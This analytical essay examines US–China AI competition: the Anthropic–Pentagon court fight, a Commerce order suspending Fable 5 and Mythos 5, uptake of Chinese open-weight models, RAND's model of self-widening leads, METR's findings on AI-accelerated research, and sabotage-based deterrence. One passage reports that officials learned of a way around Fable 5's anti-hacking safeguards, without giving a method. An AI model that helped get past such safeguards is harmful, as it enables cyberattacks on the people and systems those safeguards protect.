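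| 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Temporarily blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the defence statute |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the purchasing law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Finds that Trump's ban, the boycott and the defence designation were illegal, and blocks them permanently |
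| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the designation under the purchasing law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon had complained about the company's hostile manner in the press and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company could do so. A model does not change after delivery, Anthropic cannot access it or see what the military asks it, and the Pentagon tests every new version before use. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

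The judges in Washington worried about what Anthropic could do to a model before delivery. Restrictions that a company trains into a model remain after the customer receives it. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic then worked to fix. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear similar limits on military tasks, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but motive did not matter under this law. They also did not dispute Lin's conclusions, so both rulings can stand.

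The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, makes a broader version of the Pentagon's case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a serious concern in wartime, and the dispute came to a head just before the United States went to war with Iran. The concern is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated work.

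On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's suit (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can still buy it.

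Staff at competing companies took Anthropic's side. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington, although OpenAI had just signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

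The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking, and considered the problem narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order, but it was a blunt way to protect a lead. Chip controls stop a product from reaching particular countries, whereas this order also cut off American companies and allies and left Chinese models untouched.

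The order also undermined the administration's plan for allies to build on American technology, because it gave foreign governments that already worried about depending on American companies a clear example of what could go wrong. An Economist article in Hindustan Times reports that the outage, which Mozilla's chief technologist, Raffi Krikorian, called a "shot across the bow", led many companies to examine their dependence on individual developers and try open-weight models. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its developer or a government later decides.

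### Why customers chose Chinese models

Many customers had moved to Chinese models before the withdrawal. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay by Graylin, a technology executive at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. In May, OpenRouter's customers used models from the leading Chinese and American developers about equally, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, bringing the Chinese share of the combined total to about 64%.

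The withdrawal may have contributed to June's increase, but Zhipu also released GLM-5.2 that month, and low prices were a strong attraction throughout. In Artificial Analysis's tests, an average task cost $2.75 with Fable 5, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model.

Efficient designs and competition between hosting companies help keep open-weight models cheap. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. According to a Mozilla report, open-weight models are still behind in reasoning and complex jobs, but users widely consider them good enough for many tasks.

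In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter's figures only partly support this warning, because its customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models and may not be typical.

Counting tokens also exaggerates the commercial success of cheap models. Graylin estimates that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. At that ratio, a 64% share of tokens would earn only about 15% of the revenue. American companies would still earn most of the revenue, which helps pay for their next models, but cheap competitors limit how much they can charge.

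### Feedback in open and closed societies

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that democracies have an advantage in using AI because they can more easily find and correct their mistakes. A democratic government learns from elections, journalists and critics when its policies are failing. An authoritarian government suppresses much of this information and may hope to replace it with AI. But a system that learns from censored data will repeat the censors' mistakes, and officials may trust the results because they come from a machine. The essay adds that AI can damage democracies by making public debate more polarised.

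The essay is about how governments understand their own societies, so its argument applies only partly to building AI models. Censorship may hide public anger from a Chinese official who relies on AI, but it does not stop a programmer from noticing that code written by a model fails. Chinese developers also compete fiercely with one another, which gives them a commercial reason to fix these faults.

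Chinese developers also receive feedback from abroad because they publish their models. Users test the models, report faults and build improved versions. Graylin counts more than 180,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series. The American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

This feedback is incomplete because, as Graylin points out, Chinese developers cannot follow in detail how people use a model when they run it on their own computers or through another company's servers. A developer that runs its own service can see which requests fail and how often customers try again. American companies with closed models usually have this advantage, as do some Chinese companies, such as MiniMax, which earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad.

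Military use gives a developer much less information. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, so it learned about problems only when the Pentagon chose to report them. In Ukraine, by contrast, drone units routinely tell manufacturers what has failed.

Openness has drawbacks for a government that wants to stay ahead. It allowed Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms and a court to block part of the government's response. It also lets rivals see what works, as happened when OpenAI released o1. A closed programme avoids these problems, but the people running it may find mistakes later. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which is the kind of warning an open system is supposed to produce. The warning could have been wrong or too cautious, but the Pentagon had a chance to weigh it before anyone used Claude that way.

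The United States can also lose this advantage through its own actions. Trade associations told the California court that government contractors now feared similar treatment. A supplier that expects to be punished for public criticism may keep quiet about a fault.

### Who is using AI more

Under Ding's theory, China would gain an advantage in the long run by emphasising wide use of AI over the most powerful models. Graylin argues that China is already using "good enough" AI on a large scale. His evidence includes ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models, which have been downloaded more than 700 million times. China also accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations.

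These figures show that Chinese AI is popular, but they are weak evidence that China uses AI more than the United States does. Doubao's 100 million users are about 7% of China's population. One company can download a model many times, and many downloads come from outside China. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and do not need advanced AI.

The popularity of Chinese models abroad may even help China's rivals. If an American company uses a Chinese model to write software more cheaply, the American economy becomes more productive. Alibaba may gain cloud customers and influence over technical standards, and American AI developers lose a sale. But by Ding's measure, the country that uses the technology well benefits more than the country that supplied it.

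China's best opportunity may be in government and military use, where American adoption has been slow. Graylin writes that approving a model for secret American military work can take more than a year. The United States reportedly planned its operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. Epoch AI found that Chinese models are on average seven months behind American ones. With that gap, the Chinese military would have a more capable model in service than the American military did if it adopted China's best model within 13 months of release. Graylin says Chinese agencies face far shorter delays, but gives no figures.

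Removing Claude from the Pentagon makes the American problem of slow adoption worse, at least for a while, because its replacements also need approval and staff have to learn to use them. In the wider economy, the United States has far more of the chips needed to run AI for millions of people, an advantage that counts of users and downloads don't measure. In Ding's theory, the gains take decades, so a few years of chatbot use is too short to show which country is using AI better.

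## RAND's model of an AI lead that grows by itself

American AI companies have stayed ahead by replacing their best models before Chinese developers could pass them. A lead would last much longer if being ahead made it easier to get further ahead. Older military technologies gave their owners little such help. HMS Dreadnought did not speed up the design of the next battleship, and an atomic bomb cannot help physicists build a better one. AI could be different, because recursive self-improvement would let a good model help build its successor. A country that uses AI widely may also learn how to improve it, and if AI makes the country richer, it can buy more chips.

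The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models these possibilities mathematically. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that widens by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time for it to matter. This is narrower than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it concerns income and leaves open whether the richer side could control the poorer one. The model assumes AI that can replace people at any job, so it describes an economy that does not exist yet.

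In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses DeepSeek's R1 to explain why matching a rival's models may not be enough to erase its lead. R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models with fewer chips. But it did not give China more data centres or put AI to work in more Chinese firms, and a lead in either could keep growing after the models were equal.

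### How one gap widens another

The model has a leader and a follower, which could be countries or alliances, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and electricity. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two sides are equal, and doubling a gap squares the ratio. For example, if income were measured this way, a leader with twice its rival's income would have four times its rival's income after the gap doubled.

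Better AI is useful for more jobs, so a technology gap widens the deployment gap at a rate ρ. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, so a deployment gap widens the technology gap at a rate β. Higher income pays for more hardware, at a rate μ.

Meanwhile the follower copies, invests and catches up. λx, λz and λh are the rates at which each gap would change if nothing else affected it. A negative value means the gap shrinks. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years.

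With plentiful hardware, once any initial head start has ended, the technology and deployment gaps change each year by

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z.

Suppose both λs are negative and x stays at 1 for a while. The deployment gap then settles where the push from better technology equals the follower's catching up, at z = ρ/|λz|. A deployment gap of that size adds βρ/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx|. The technology gap therefore widens if

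βρ > λx·λz.

In words, the gap widens if AI and its use improve each other faster than the follower can copy the technology and adopt it.

Scarce hardware limits how much AI the leader can run, so h takes the place of z. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is x + h, and

change in x = λx·x + β·h

change in h = μ(x + h) + λh·h.

By the same reasoning, the gap widens if

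βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The loop now includes income, because better AI earns the leader more money to buy hardware for using and improving its AI. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader, because the follower can't afford the scarce hardware.

Sytsma gives illustrative values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", where all three λs are −0.25, AI progress stalls and rivals soon catch up. In the "stable gap", where all three are −0.15, the leader stays moderately ahead. In the "development flywheel", where all three are −0.20, rivals copy quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from using AI.

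| Scenario | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λx·λz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625, narrows | 0.0005 < 0.06, narrows |
| Stable gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens | 0.010 < 0.015, narrows |
| Development flywheel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.09 > 0.02, widens |

In the stable-gap scenario, the gap stays nearly constant only because hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware, the same parameter values make it widen. Even with scarce hardware, the equations imply that the gap shrinks by about 2% a year in the long run, which is hard to notice over Sytsma's 20 years. In the flywheel scenario, the gap doubles roughly every year with plentiful hardware and every four and a half years with scarce hardware.

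In this model, hardware is scarce when the leader's advantage in using AI would otherwise exceed its advantage in hardware. The United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China but a far smaller advantage in using AI, so its hardware is plentiful in the model's sense. It would become scarce only if the US advantage in using AI grew much larger.

Neither condition requires recursive self-improvement. If AI progress does reinforce itself, λx is positive, and the gap widens whatever the other values are.

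### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it had an outside advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. Investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

Over 20 simulated years, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 51% of runs. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year's spending would equal ten years of the follower's output.

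About 21% of runs converged, meaning the gap tended to close. In the remaining 28%, it tended to widen but did not reach a hundredfold. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive advantages too, although the leader in them was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged. With fast investment, extending it from 3 to 24 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%, while the share of runs that converged stayed between 20% and 22%. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on the feedback loops, and its initial size mostly affects how extreme the gap becomes.

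Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel usually hit a hardware limit as deployment grew, and reinvestment then took over.

These shares depend heavily on the range of λx values Sytsma chose before running the model. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of runs assumed self-reinforcing progress (a positive λx), which guarantees that the gap widens.

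About 2,500 of the runs should have had a positive λx, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 5–6% did, and more than half converged. Someone who thought self-reinforcing progress had a one-in-five chance would therefore get a 20% chance of a hundredfold gap from the same model, instead of the 51% across all runs.

Even that figure would not be a forecast, because Sytsma had no evidence to narrow the ranges of β and ρ and so drew both evenly from 0 to 1. Most economists would also question whether anything like a hundredfold gap could open between large economies in 20 years, since nothing comparable has happened before.

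The upper limit for λx rests on a chain of assumptions as well. Sytsma started from an estimate that software progress in AI grows at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposed that automating AI research would make it four times as fast. Half of this progress would matter for the quality of the leader's technology, and a quarter of the effect would survive copying by rivals. The result is

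0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which Sytsma rounded down to 0.50.

The quarter that survives copying is a guess about how fast AI knowledge spreads, which is the question in dispute. The calculation also doesn't match the model. It estimates a fixed amount that a permanently faster leader would add to the technology gap each year, but the model's λx term makes the yearly addition grow with the existing gap. The two agree only when x is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Beyond that point, the model widens the gap faster than the estimate supports.

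### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies, which slows its research and its purchases of hardware. China's controls on rare earths and chipmaking metals are the closest real example of this by a follower. The other response, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

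The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

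Denial works well against a lead that depends on reinvestment because it weakens several parts of the reinvestment loop at once. It does little against self-reinforcing progress, partly because of the values Sytsma assumed. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. If the starting values of λx are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, that reduction makes about 12% of them negative. In the other cases, denial can only delay the gap.

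Strong denial was more effective when it started early, preventing about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps driven by self-reinforcing progress. *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about ten years in such cases, though a few took only three. Without self-reinforcing progress, the median was 14.5 years.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. The results support this less clearly when progress does not reinforce itself. In that case, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, and when denial started at the fivefold mark, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial. However, there were only about 80 such runs.

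The model leaves out much of what has reduced leads in the past. It has two blocs and no allies or neutral countries, so the follower cannot find partners as Britain did with France. The blocs do not trade with each other, and the strength of each loop never changes. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of widening forever. In the model, AI also does what its owners want, so a leader never loses control of its systems or has to slow down to make them safe.

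A large income gap also does not guarantee control. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam and Afghanistan, though it was vastly more powerful than its opponents. A hundredfold gap with China could still matter enormously, but the leading country would need a way to turn its money into power over a country with nuclear weapons.

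### Whether AI progress reinforces itself

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on Sytsma's key assumption. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

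Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3. The benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, research as a whole could speed up by much less. If AI made four-fifths of a project instant and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only five times as fast. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, however quickly they write the code.

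Outside tests suggest that people still do the hardest part of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had published. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it is not.

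These findings are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, so it can speed up their work without being able to replace them. They also have unreleased models that may be better at research than the ones Epoch tested. The tests may also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

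AI can speed up research, though, without making progress self-reinforcing. If AI doubled the speed of research once and the speed then stayed the same, a leader would gain a fixed amount on its rival each year. For λx to be positive in Sytsma's model, each improvement must also make the next one come faster. METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time. This could be the early stage of such a process, or AI could be taking over the easier parts of research and soon run out of them.

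Arbel and Tokson expect this growth to run out. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and in AI each gain in performance has required a much larger increase in computing power. They think hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit progress however good the software becomes, and that China may have advantages in some of these.

Progress at Anthropic accelerated without faster growth in compute, which is evidence that diminishing returns had not already set in. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Sytsma's median path to a hundredfold gap takes ten years, so even a correct one-year forecast would not rule out an obstacle later in that period.

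Arbel and Tokson also argue that followers will catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. This is less convincing while progress is still accelerating. A follower that enters the same process seven months after the leader and moves through it at the same speed stays seven months behind. But if progress has doubled in speed, those seven months contain as much improvement as 14 months did before, so the leader's advantage in capability grows. The follower would start to narrow that gap only once diminishing returns eventually slowed the leader down.

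A national lead also depends on whether rivals get the same benefit. METR compared Anthropic with its own past and did not measure how much AI speeds up Chinese developers. Replacing the fourfold speed-up in Sytsma's calculation with METR's doubling gives a λx of about 0.18, large enough for the gap to widen. But that calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research. Chinese developers also use AI in their work, and Alibaba used Anthropic's Claude to help build its training tools.

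Secrecy could preserve some of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Rivals might also learn less from the leader as more of its progress came from unreleased models, which they could steal but not distil.

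The evidence supports a fairly large contribution from AI to AI research at one company, but it does not yet show a positive λx between the United States and China. A government planning for the next few years would be unwise to treat that possibility as remote, and wrong to take 51% as the chance of a hundredfold gap.

### Whether rivals would wait

In Sytsma's main test of responses, the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich. It never uses force, even in tests where it acts earlier. A real government that expected to fall permanently behind might act much sooner. American officials debated preventive war in the 1940s while their country held the lead, but with AI, the side that is behind may have the stronger motive for such a war.

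Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The most capable AI needs large data centres, which rivals can find, spy on and attack. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, they could ruin its training runs with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, damage the data centres. Each state would know this, so none would try to get that far ahead.

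Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. If it worked as they hope, rivals would disable any project before its lead could become decisive.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this arrangement would be stable. It works only if states can see how far rival projects have progressed and can sabotage them. Both are probably possible while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change if new methods needed fewer. A project's security would also have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in. If a company protected its models well against theft, rival countries would be less able to check what it was doing and might become more afraid.

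Even with good access, it would be hard to tell when a rival had gone too far. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI research speeds up gradually, inside data centres that also serve ordinary customers. METR had 11 weeks and Anthropic's permission to use its internal data, but its estimate of the speed-up still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one.

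If governments believe Sytsma's results, false alarms become more likely. The results suggest that a follower facing self-reinforcing progress will probably fail if it waits for a clear income gap, so it has reason to act on weaker evidence. The simulated responses are economic, and starting them too early would waste money and damage trade, but sabotaging a data centre because of a false alarm could start a war.

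Sabotage may also only delay the state it targets. That state could rebuild, spread its chips over more sites and improve its defences, and the attacker would then have to strike again or accept defeat. Each round would give both governments more reason to expect the worst of each other.

A race makes these incentives stronger. Mateusz argues that a state unsure of winning may prefer to attack its rival before either side has decisive AI. Even a state that expects to win could be tempted to attack to remove the remaining chance of losing. *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that Mateusz cites, argues that the case for racing is self-defeating. The case assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, the losing state also understands it and has a strong reason to stop the winner by force.

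The argument is strongest if losing would leave a country defenceless. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. A country confident that it could still retaliate has less need to strike first. For the same reason, the leader would gain less from being ahead. But such confidence is hard to have, because no government can be sure what a much more capable AI could do.

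A mistaken belief alone could therefore cause an attack. American leaders have publicly promised "unquestioned" dominance in AI, and a rival may take this literally even if they mean a commercial lead. Mateusz found no clear sign, as of early 2025, that China's leaders were seeking AI for world domination, and warned that an American project with that aim could provoke a Chinese one.

A leader could try to calm its rivals by offering them a share of the benefits. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies distribute the gains from powerful AI to a widening group of countries in return for their support. But a leader whose advantage grew by itself would need that support less every year, and its rivals could not make it keep its promise. To solve this problem, Stafford and Trager suggested sharing knowledge instead of money, but a government determined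 to stay far ahead would be reluctant to do that.
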